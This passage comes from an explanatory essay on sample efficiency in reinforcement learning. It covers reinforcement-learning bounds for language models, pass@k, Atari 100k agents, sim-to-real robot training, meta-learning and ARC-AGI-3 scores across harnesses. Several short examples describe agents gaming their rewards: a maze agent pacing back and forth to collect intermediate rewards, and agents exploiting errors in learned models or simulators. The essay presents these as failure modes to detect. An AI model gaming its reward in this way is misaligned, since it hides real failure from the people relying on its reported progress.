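If the ratio is above 1, training makes the choice more likely on average, and if it is below 1, less likely. Suppose the ratio for the correct skill stays at or above 1 + α at every step and the ratios for all other skills stay below 1. The number of updates needed is then at most proportional to

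$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\frac{S^2}{m^2}\,\log\frac{S}{m}$$

where S is the number of steps and m is the smaller of two numbers: the permitted error and the lowest initial probability of choosing the correct skill at any step. Twice as many steps therefore require about four times as many updates.

However, the formula counts updates, not attempts. Before each update, the model keeps trying until it has a full batch of successes, so a low pass rate makes every update expensive. Barzilai and colleagues give an example in which each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by λ. Take 20 steps with a 50% chance of the correct choice at each:

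| Chance of recovering from a wrong step (λ) | Advantage α | Factor 1 + 1/α | Initial pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.1 | 1 in 156,000 |

When a mistake nearly always makes the attempt fail, each success is much stronger evidence that its steps were correct, and the bound on the number of updates is 4.5 times lower. But at the start of training, each success takes about 19,000 times as many attempts. The number of attempts therefore may not grow quadratically even when the number of updates does.

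A high pass rate doesn't guarantee fast learning either. In one of their tasks, the answer is whether certain bits in a string contain an odd or even number of 1s, and the model has to find out which bits count. Any wrong selection of bits still gives the right answer half the time, so the model starts with a pass rate of about 50%. But a correct choice about one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With 30 bits, the advantage α is about one in 537 million, so the model is rewarded often but gets almost no information about which choices to keep.

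Training can also settle on the wrong method. In the smallest example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The checker always accepts "1, 1", but it accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability p at each position. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. These probabilities are equal at p = ⅓, so training reaches a pass rate of 100% if p starts above ⅓ but stops at 50% if p starts below it.

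A base model with p = 0.3 starts with a pass rate of 33.5%, and one with p = 0.4 starts at 34%. That difference is too small to detect with almost any test, yet only the second model learns to succeed every time. These results are for very large batches, where chance has no effect. In practice, noise or deliberate exploration might move a model past the threshold.

### New ability or greater reliability

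If reinforcement learning works by making rare successes common, it may add no ability that the base model lacked. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Barzilai and colleagues summarise the best-known result, by Yue and colleagues (2025), as showing that training in many cases improved pass@k only when k was small, and that the trained models often did worse than their base models when k was large. On this view, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Liu and colleagues (2025) claim the opposite in the subtitle of *ProRL*, which is that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundaries of language models.

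The curves can cross, as in this invented example. A base model solves each of 50 problems 30% of the time and each of another 50 only 1% of the time. After training, it solves each of 60 problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.5% | 57% | 96% |
| Trained model | 54% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer. But it can no longer solve 40 problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts, which matters if an automatic check can pick out the right answer. Losing them also harms further training, because those problems no longer produce any rewards.

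A high pass@k at large k can be misleading, however. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random gets a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,000 of 63%. A model that narrows the answer down to 50 candidates without solving the problem would reach 99% at k = 256. When only the final answer is checked, pass@k therefore counts lucky guesses and faulty reasoning as successes. Tests that run a whole program, or a checker that verifies a complete proof, are much harder to pass in these ways.

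The measure also hides large improvements. A problem with a pass rate of 2% has a pass@256 of more than 99%. If training raises the pass rate to 90%, pass@256 hardly changes, although the average number of attempts needed for a success falls from 50 to about one. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% fails all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so a score of zero at k = 256 doesn't show that the base model can't solve the problem.

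A claim that training has added an ability needs a limit on k, the number of attempts, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability and, with unlimited attempts, would eventually write any correct solution. Suppose training takes 5 million attempts and raises the pass rate on a class of problems from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The base model then needs an average of 100,000 attempts per problem and the trained model needs ten, so after about 50 problems training has saved as many attempts as it used. The saving is the same whether people call the result a new ability or a more reliable old one.

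Part of the improvement can come from what the model already knows. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) had each model generate up to 50 responses and kept the one to which the model itself gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave better results than greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token at each step. For some combinations of model and task, they then trained the model on its own selected responses, which improved its performance significantly. The process used no outside reward or information about the right answers, so the gain must have come from knowledge the base model already had. Their theory again depends on coverage, although one of their algorithms can reduce that dependence by exploring deliberately.

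Other evidence suggests that training can go further by combining existing skills. Barzilai and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which language models appeared to learn new ways to combine skills they had from pretraining, though it remained unclear whether they could learn completely new skills. Rajaraman and colleagues cite work in which models made progress on tasks with an initial pass@k near zero after trainers chose suitable practice problems. The calculation with ten stretches shows why this is possible. The base model can already complete each short stretch some of the time, but its pass rate on the full task is one in ten billion, and training can raise that to 99%.

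The two sides may therefore both be right, but about different training conditions. If a model trains only on problems it already solves sometimes, training is likely to do little more than make those successes reliable. If the problems grow longer as the model improves, it can learn to produce solutions that the base model almost never would. To test this fairly, researchers would need to compare pass@k on problems of several lengths, with answers that are hard to guess, and report how many attempts were used in training.

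### Training on similar work first

Trainers can also raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins by training the base model on worked solutions to similar problems. If this raises the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², the first success takes 100 attempts on average instead of 10,000. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, that saves 198 million tokens per problem. Demonstrations serve the same purpose in robotics.

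Worked solutions are expensive when experts have to write them, and Rajaraman and colleagues also use their curriculum to reduce how many are needed. The usual approach collects solutions to all the training problems, about d/ε of them. Their algorithm first runs the current models on each problem, then collects solutions only for selected ones, favouring those the models get wrong. This reduces the number of solutions to about d·log(1/ε), ignoring other logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and an error of 1%, that is about 460 solutions instead of 10,000.

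For models that sample their responses randomly, as language models usually do, the guarantee weakens to a pass rate of at least 60% on all but a fraction ε of the problems. If each problem has a single correct answer, taking the most common answer from several attempts restores high accuracy.

The value of related practice can also be measured in bits. If a checker only accepts or rejects complete answers, finding a 20-bit answer can take about a million checks, as with the combination lock. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) shows that each bit the learner gets from an easier, related task can halve the number of checks, so ten well-chosen bits reduce it to about a thousand. A pass rate of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to about 13 missing bits, and practice that raises the rate to 10⁻² supplies half of them.

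With a perfect checker and a fixed set of related tasks, a learner with a strict limit on its number of tries loses nothing by doing all the related tasks before the main one. If the checker makes mistakes, this order can be much worse than switching between the related tasks and the main one, because a learner that switches can use the checker's replies to see which related task would help most.

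Information in the training data helps only if the model uses it. Yueksel trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on artificial tasks where he could calculate how many useful bits the related tasks provided. Within a fixed training budget, the model used all of those bits when the hidden structure had 5 dimensions and none when it had 11. The effect of extra training data on p therefore has to be measured, using new attempts at problems that the data did not contain.

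## Getting more learning from each interaction

DQN, which had no pretrained knowledge, needed 200 million frames of each Atari game. Later agents learned more from each interaction, and so reached similar average scores on 26 of these games with 400,000 frames per game. Agents can also use experience that is easier to obtain, such as simulated play or a person's demonstrations. Most of these methods require more computation, and any of them can lead the agent to learn something false.

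### Two hours of Atari

An Atari agent usually repeats each action for four frames, so DQN's 200 million frames were 50 million interactions. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 100,000 interactions per game, or just under two hours of play at normal speed. The benchmark leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where, as the explanatory essay *EfficientZero* points out, even the first reward is hard to get.

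To compare games with different scoring, researchers place each result on a scale where random play is 0% and a person is 100%:

$$\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{random score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random score}}$$

The human scores are fixed values from DeepMind's original work on DQN, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points and a person scores 30.5. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%, an agent with 414 points gets 1,432%. In Private Eye, where a person scores 69,571, an agent with 97 points gets 0.1%. One game like Breakout can dominate the mean, so most papers also give the median.

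### Replaying stored experience

A basic policy-gradient agent uses each episode for one update and then discards it. DQN instead stores its interactions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them. It can reuse old interactions because it learns the values of actions. If turning right at a junction led to a dead end, that is still good evidence about the junction after the policy changes.

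The replay ratio is the number of updates per interaction. DQN makes one update for every four interactions, a ratio of 0.25. With batches of 32, it uses each interaction eight times on average. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), an agent from 2023, performs best at a ratio of 8, where batches of 32 would use each interaction 256 times on average. Over 100,000 interactions BBF makes 800,000 updates, while DQN makes 12.5 million over its full training. BBF needs 500 times fewer interactions than DQN but only about 16 times fewer updates, and each update takes more computation because its network is much larger.

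Extra updates can also reinforce the agent's errors. To estimate an action's value, DQN adds the reward to the highest value it predicts for the next state. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 0.5, and the agent's estimates have random errors of about 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65 on average. The agent then uses this inflated number to update its estimate for the previous state, which spreads the error backwards. New experience would soon correct the estimate, but an agent that makes many updates between interactions can spread the error widely before then.

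One remedy is to average the predictions of several networks. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five copies of BBF into an agent called MeanQ-BBF. If the five networks' errors were independent, averaging would reduce the overestimate in the example from 0.15 to about 0.07. Each network's update uses predictions from all five, so training took about eight times as much computation as training BBF.

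Old data causes a separate problem when an agent computes a value target by adding several recorded rewards to its own prediction of later ones. The recorded rewards depend partly on what an earlier, weaker policy did next, so the total no longer reflects what the current policy would achieve. In the game Up N Down, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*) measured an average value-target error of 0.44 for the newest data and 0.66 for data from the first fifth of training.

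When replay fails in these ways, the learning curve usually rises quickly and then flattens or falls, while the agent's predicted values keep rising. A direct way to detect the problem is to compare the return predicted at the start of an episode with the actual return.

### Practising in a learned model

An agent can also use its experience to learn a model of its environment, and then practise in that model. SimPLe, an agent from 2019, learned to predict the next frames of a game. After every 6,400 real interactions, it practised for at least 800,000 imagined ones. With 100,000 real interactions, it performed far better than standard agents, which seemed to show the value of a learned model.

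Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, offered a simpler explanation for SimPLe's advantage. Imagined experience can contain no more information about the game than the real data behind it, but it gives the agent many more updates. Kielak raised the replay ratio of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, from 0.25 to 8 and made a few smaller changes. The retuned agent beat SimPLe on 13 of the 26 games and lost on the other 13. It finished training within 24 hours, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Most of SimPLe's apparent advantage therefore came from making more updates than the agents it was compared with were allowed.

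EfficientZero, the agent that Ye and colleagues built, makes a stronger case for learned models. It is based on MuZero, which converts the screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state and learns to predict how each action changes that state. Before it acts, MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions in this model and, like AlphaGo Zero, trains its policy to imitate the search's choices. With only 100,000 interactions, MuZero reached a mean of 56% and a median of 23%. EfficientZero made three changes:

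1. **Consistency.** MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and the search's choices, which provide little information. EfficientZero also compares the predicted hidden state with the one computed from the next real screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
2. **Total reward over several steps.** In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say in which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of rewards over a stretch of play instead of each reward separately.
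3. **Correction for old data.** The older a recording is, the fewer of its rewards EfficientZero uses. It replaces the rest with a value from a new search with the current policy.

Ye and colleagues removed one change at a time:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the correction for old data | 147% | 84% |
| Without the prediction of total reward | 148% | 55% |
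| Without consistency | 88% | 34% |

The consistency term changes what the agent learns in each update, not how many updates it makes. Kielak's explanation therefore doesn't account for its effect, which was the largest of the three.

Small errors in a learned model add up over a plan. If the model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, a five-step plan is entirely correct 90% of the time, and a 15-step plan 74%. The agent also tends to exploit errors that make its return look higher. If the model of a maze has a gap where the real maze has a wall, the agent will practise going through the gap. The return in the model then keeps rising while the real return stays flat, so a learning curve based on imagined episodes is not reliable evidence of progress.

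*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) limits this damage by using the model selectively. Its agent relies on recorded rewards early in training, when the model is poor, and for recent data, which the current policy or a similar one produced. It uses the model's estimates only later in training, and only for older data.

Learned models vary widely in how much computation they need. On simulated robot tasks, TD-MPC2, another agent that plans with a model, predicts 9,216 hidden states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicts 32 and performs about as well. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) describes an agent that uses a simpler model and trains on an Atari game in 1.5 hours on one data-centre chip.

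### The best scores so far

| Agent | Interactions per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 50 million | 220% | 96% |
| SimPLe (2019) | 100,000 | 44% | 14% |
| Retuned Rainbow (2020) | 100,000 | 26% | 20% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 100,000 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | 100,000 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 100,000 | 243% | 129% |

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. The game-by-game scores that Wang and colleagues report for EfficientZero V2 give a mean of 268% and a median of 123%, which don't match the summary figures printed below them. EfficientZero V2 is ahead of BBF on either set of numbers.

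An agent can have a high average score and still fail completely at some games. EfficientZero V2 scores below human level in 11 of the 26 games, and more than a third of its total comes from Breakout and Demon Attack. It scores 0 in Freeway, the same as random play, while the retuned Rainbow scored 25 and a person scores about 30.

Feigenbaum and colleagues report results for the newer MeanQ-BBF as an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs. At a replay ratio of 2, chosen to save computation, MeanQ-BBF reached 0.96 and BBF reached 0.84. A single BBF network with about as many parameters as MeanQ-BBF's five networks combined reached only 0.72 and took 14 times as much computation as BBF. EfficientZero V2's game-by-game scores give an interquartile mean of about 1.26, so MeanQ-BBF probably doesn't set a new record at this setting.

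### Why rankings change with the budget

The best agent at 100,000 interactions may not be the best at 50 million. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that years of research overlooked this. Researchers usually compared new agents for small interaction budgets with the agents that had performed best at 200 million frames, assuming these would also perform best at small budgets.

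Korkmaz's proof uses an earlier result for agents that compute values as weighted sums of d features. Over K episodes of H steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the best achievable regret in the worst case is

$$H\left(d\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{d}\;\mathcal{I}\,K\right)$$

where 𝓘 measures how far the features fall short of representing the values exactly. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the lasting cost of imperfect features. Take a small model with 10 features and an error of 0.01, and a large one with 100 features and an error of 0.0001:

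| | Regret per step of horizon, 100,000 episodes | Regret per step of horizon, 50 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 6,300 | 1.65 million |
| Large model | 32,000 | 760,000 |

The small model is five times better at first but ends up more than twice as bad. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. Korkmaz's conclusion that results at a large budget carry no relevant information about results at a small one is too strong.

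Experiments show that the ranking of agents can reverse when they have less experience to learn from. At 100,000 interactions, dueling DQN, a simple agent from 2016, did better than three later agents that learn the whole distribution of returns, although those agents are stronger at 200 million frames. DrQ, an agent designed to learn from few interactions, had a reported gain of 82% over its baseline, but one version was only slightly ahead of dueling DQN and another was behind.

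Ye and colleagues found that EfficientZero's correction for old data is unnecessary when data is plentiful, and that predicting total reward helps mainly early in training. Wang and colleagues say that EfficientZero V2's lead also narrows with more interactions. An estimate for 50 million interactions therefore shouldn't include the full saving that a method achieved at 100,000.

This also makes progress harder to measure. In 2021, Dorner estimated that the number of samples needed to reach a fixed score halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari, every 5 to 24 months on simulated control tasks where the agent receives exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months on control tasks where it receives images. Dorner noted that two of the most efficient Atari results from 2019 were essentially Rainbow with different settings, so part of the trend came from more attention to learning from few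 samples.

Comparing DQN with EfficientZero gives a rough update. Between February 2015 and November 2021, the experience needed to reach a median score near human level on the 26 games fell by a factor of 500, halving about every nine months. This is slightly faster than Dorner's range, but the comparison includes only two agents and the easier games.

### Demonstrations and logged data

A person playing Atari for an hour at 15 actions a second produces 54,000 interactions, most of them more useful than random play. The simplest way to use them is imitation, where the agent learns to choose the action the person chose in each state. Imitation needs no rewards or exploration, but someone has to provide the demonstrations.

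An imitator that errs on 1% of its actions completes only 37% of its 100-step episodes without an error. After an error, it may be in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it has no example to follow. Its learning curve usually starts high and levels off near or below the demonstrator's performance, and more training on the same recordings doesn't help.

Offline reinforcement learning can do better than the demonstrator because it also uses the recorded rewards. If one recording has a good first half and another a good second half, the agent can combine them. However, it may overrate actions that don't appear in the recordings, and it can't try them to find out. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore lowers its estimates for such actions.

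The choice of method can matter a great deal. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares several methods on 52 Atari games. In Amidar, imitation scored 0.94 on the paper's normalized scale, CQL scored 1.16, and another offline method, BCQ, scored 0.01. In Asterix, all three scored between 1.09 and 1.34. Each figure summarizes the best quarter of the settings tested, so BCQ's low score in Amidar wasn't due to one poorly chosen setting.

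An agent can also start from demonstrations and then practise. Its performance often drops when practice begins, because its value estimates are still poor outside the situations in the demonstrations and its first updates rely on them. Keeping the demonstrations in the replay buffer reduces the drop. If performance doesn't recover, the agent is losing what it learned from the demonstrations faster than it learns from practice.

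### Intermediate rewards

Rewards for partial progress give an agent more information per episode, but they take work to design, and a careless design can reward the wrong behaviour.

In the six-by-six maze, suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every move that brings the agent closer to the exit. Going straight to the exit then earns 2, half of it from the ten moves. But an agent that steps back and forth for all 100 moves gets closer 50 times and earns 5, so it learns never to leave. The designer can prevent this by also subtracting 0.1 for every move away from the exit, so that stepping back and forth earns nothing. In general, if the extra reward is the change in some measure of progress, the gains and losses along any loop cancel.

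If an agent paces up and down to collect intermediate rewards, its total reward would look excellent while the share of episodes that reach the exit falls towards zero. Anyone judging an agent with intermediate rewards therefore needs to see a learning curve for that share as well.

### Training in simulation before the real task

Learning from fewer real-world interactions is most useful in robotics. Wang and colleagues cite a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects in a robot hand using camera images. At ten actions a second, this would take almost four months of nonstop practice. Engineers therefore usually train robots in simulation and transfer the finished policy to the real machine.

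The standard training method for this is PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates. That is acceptable when simulated data is cheap, but simulating a humanoid's many joints and contacts is more expensive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, developed an alternative that keeps up to 10 million interactions in a replay buffer. They tested it on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk without cameras:

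| Task on the real robot | Simulated training with FlashSAC | Simulated training with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | about 20 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Climbing stairs | about 4 hours | nearly 20 hours |

These are elapsed times for training in simulation, not hours of practice on the robot. Kim and colleagues trained FlashSAC for 50 million interactions on each of 25 other simulated tasks. A real robot acting 50 times a second would need more than 11 days to collect that many.

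FlashSAC learns quickly even with a low replay ratio. It runs 1,024 simulations in parallel and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new interactions. With batches of 2,048, it uses each interaction about four times. When Kim and colleagues tested it with a single slow simulator, they switched to one update per interaction and batches of 512, so it used each interaction about 512 times. The right amount of reuse therefore depends on how quickly the agent can collect new data. Too large a buffer can also slow learning. With 50 million stored interactions instead of 10 million, the agent trained less often on its recent, better attempts, although its final performance was slightly higher.

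The main risk is that the simulator differs from reality. A policy may depend on a floor that grips slightly better than the real one, or on motors that respond without delay. To prevent this, engineers randomly vary the simulator's properties during training, a technique called domain randomization. The policy then has to work on many slightly different robots, and ideally the real robot falls within that range. Kim and colleagues also trained part of the network to infer the robot's properties from its recent movements. They varied the terrain too, raising the stairs from 0 to 23 centimetres as the robot improved. The robot then climbed real stairs whose dimensions differed from those in training.

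Domain randomization makes the task harder, so the agent usually needs more simulated interactions to learn it. A policy that works on a wide range of robots may also be slower or more cautious than one tuned to a single robot.

If a simulator is inaccurate, a policy can keep improving in simulation while getting worse on the real robot. Engineers can check for this by saving the policy at several points in training and testing each version on the robot. Twenty real attempts per version are usually enough to tell a 60% success rate from the 95% that the simulator predicted. If later versions do better in simulation but worse on the robot, the agent is learning to exploit the simulator's errors, and more training in simulation will widen the gap between simulated and real performance. The robot can then practise on the real task, starting from the best version. At ten actions a second, 100,000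 real interactions take 2.8 hours, plus the time to reset the robot after each attempt.

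## Learning a new task within a few attempts, compared with people

The best Atari agents in the previous section still need about two hours of play per game, while a person usually works out a new game within minutes. A network can come close to that speed if its training has prepared it to learn. This training is slow and changes the network's weights over many episodes. The network can then learn a new task quickly with its weights fixed, by using what it has just observed to act differently on its next attempt.

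### How slow learning produces fast learning

Suppose a reward lies behind one of four doors, and the agent opens one door per episode. The reward stays behind the same door for ten episodes and then moves to a random one. An agent without a memory finds the reward an average of 2.5 times in ten episodes. More training doesn't help, because the reward's location in one block of ten episodes can't be used to predict its location in the next. An agent with a memory can try the doors in turn until it finds the reward and then keep opening that door, which yields an average of 8.5 rewards in ten episodes.

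An agent can learn this second strategy through ordinary reinforcement learning if the return covers the whole block and the agent keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Opening an untried door then gets credit for rewards in later episodes. After training, the agent follows the strategy stored in its weights and keeps the number of the door in its memory. Training an agent to learn in this way is called meta-learning.

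Duan and colleagues built an early version, RL², in 2016. Their network carries a set of numbers from each step to the next and receives its previous action and reward as inputs. The training program clears those numbers only when the task changes. In 2023, DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale in AdA (Adaptive Agent), which trained in a simulated 3D world on a vast range of tasks with different layouts, goals and hidden rules about how objects interact. Training automatically favoured tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. On new tasks from the same world, AdA improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did.

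Such agents learn quickly because they learned in training what kind of task to expect. At the start of a block, the agent with four doors needs to find out only which door has the reward, which is two bits of information. The minimum experience needed by an agent that knows nothing about its task therefore doesn't apply. If the reward moved to a fifth door that had never had the reward during training, the agent might never open it.

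Language models adapt to information in their context window, the text they can process at once. Pretraining encourages this because names, notation and rules introduced early in a document help to predict later passages. When a model uses tools, the context also contains its own attempts and their results, so it can adapt to those too.

### Which experience to count

Suppose one agent trains for 10 million episodes on varied tasks and can then learn any similar task in ten episodes, while another learns each task from scratch in 100,000 episodes. After about 100 tasks, the two have used the same total number of episodes. Someone who already has the trained agent needs only ten episodes for a new task, but someone who has to build it must also count the 10 million training episodes. To interpret a claim that an agent learned something "in ten attempts", a reader therefore also needs to know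 how much training came before and how closely the training tasks resembled the new one.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests fast learning with 135 small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. In the game BP35, for example, the player has to discover that gravity can point upwards and that clicking a green support removes it.

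Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it. The designers' threshold for random play was one success in 10,000 attempts, so an untrained agent could need thousands of attempts to get its first reward.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level score is

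$$S=\min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115%.) Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, so using very few actions on early levels doesn't make up for failing to complete later ones.

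Suppose an agent solves the first four levels of a six-level game with twice as many actions as a human, then gets stuck. It scores 25% × 10/21, or 12%. If it had used only as many actions as a human on those four levels, it would have scored 48%.

### What the human baseline measures

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco, gave each one a single try at each game, and kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and people completed every level in 145 of those attempts (42%). OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games.

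At first, h was the number of actions the second-best person took on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced it with the median, because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that skill alone could not match. The median covers only people who completed the level, so on a hard level, an agent that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player, who is better than the typical player.

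### From 0.50% to 99.9%

The best model at the March 2026 release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the revised rules. In a six-level game, solving only the first level at human speed earns 4.8%, so a score of 0.50% is equivalent to doing that in about one game in ten. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, cites this figure for comparison with its own result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two September scores for Astra, from runs that differed only in the harness (the program that passes screens to the model and moves back to the game) and in how long the model reasoned.

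| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Provider-neutral | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Provider-neutral | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Provider-neutral | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider-neutral ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's context management ("Provider Adapter") | 99.9% |

OpenAI had found in July that two settings in the official harness lowered the model's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 screens, while a complete game can take hundreds of moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6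 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

What a model learns quickly is stored only in its context, so a harness that deletes the context also deletes that learning. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it selects. In the Provider Adapter it also keeps its reasoning, and it scores 96.7% even with the reasoning effort set to "none". Standard scores compare models under equal conditions, and they partly reflect how well each model takes notes. The Adapter score better indicates how fast Astra learns in a product that keeps its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different harnesses. In the same harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

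Some harnesses also contain knowledge that people gained from the games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the public game TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. One has to know whether the designers had seen the games before treating such a score as a measure of learning speed.

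### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

People were paid for solving games, not for using fewer actions, and they had about 20 minutes per game. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than thinking, so some of their extra actions saved time. Like the people, the models didn't know how ARC Prize would score them, but they had no time limit.

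In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while they played the public games. They compared 144 games that people completed with 119 that language models completed in specially designed harnesses.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking actions made without a hypothesis | 41% | 11% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49% | 49% |
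| Actions between a rule's first effect and its recognition | 91 | 24 |
| Further actions to finish a level once all its main rules were known | 95 | 49 |

Models recognised rules after far fewer actions than people did, but they also needed fewer actions after they understood a level, so only part of their advantage comes from learning faster. The comparison also favours the models because the researchers asked people for detailed commentary rather than speed, and because a person may understand a rule well before mentioning it, whereas a model's written reasoning usually records when it understood.

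Slow learning may not have been the only reason for the low ARC-AGI-3 scores in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games without the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, needed 29 steps per level in the text games, while people needed 47. Five games are a small sample, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 came from visual and spatial reasoning.

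### Prior experience or a better algorithm

People bring a great deal of knowledge to a new game. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by removing visual cues from a simple platform game. For example, they drew meaningful objects as plain blocks and hid which surfaces could support the player. When the main cues about objects were masked together, people needed more than 20 minutes instead of under 2, and they explored almost at random. Losing most of these cues had little effect on a reinforcement-learning agent playing a smaller version of the game, because the agent had never used them.

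ARC-AGI-3 leaves out letters, numbers and pictures of real things, but players still know about objects, gravity and games in general. One of Liu and colleagues' participants thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games. Such analogies appeared in 26% of people's completed games and 22% of language models'.

Researchers disagree about how much of human speed this knowledge explains. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the brain also has a better learning algorithm. He accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving car's enormous training data is unfair, since the teenager has years of other experience. But he argues that no known algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, companies would have used it, because it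 would be much easier than what they do.

The opposing argument is that people are pretrained too, by evolution and by two decades of seeing, moving and talking. On this view, driving lessons only fine-tune a system that already understands roads, objects and other people's intentions. Larger networks tend to learn more from each example, and the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Self-driving car companies may not have trained their systems this way because a large enough network would not fit in a car's computer.

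The size of that pretraining is also in dispute. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Ord estimated that GPT-4 was trained on 10¹³ tokens, about 100,000 times as many. Sight, sound and touch could make up the difference in raw data. Byrnes replies that people who are born blind, or who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as others at tasks that don't directly require the missing senses, which would be surprising if human intelligence depended on the quantity of sensory data.

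Dubey's experiment shows that people learn much more slowly without their usual knowledge, but not how efficiently they acquired that knowledge. Astra's result shows that a pretrained network can learn some new tasks with fewer interactions than people, at least in small games with fixed rules and no randomness. Neither shows whether the brain needs less experience than a network over a lifetime. A fair test would give a network a child's experience, excluding any driving, and then 30 hours of driving lessons.

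### Learning that never reaches the weights

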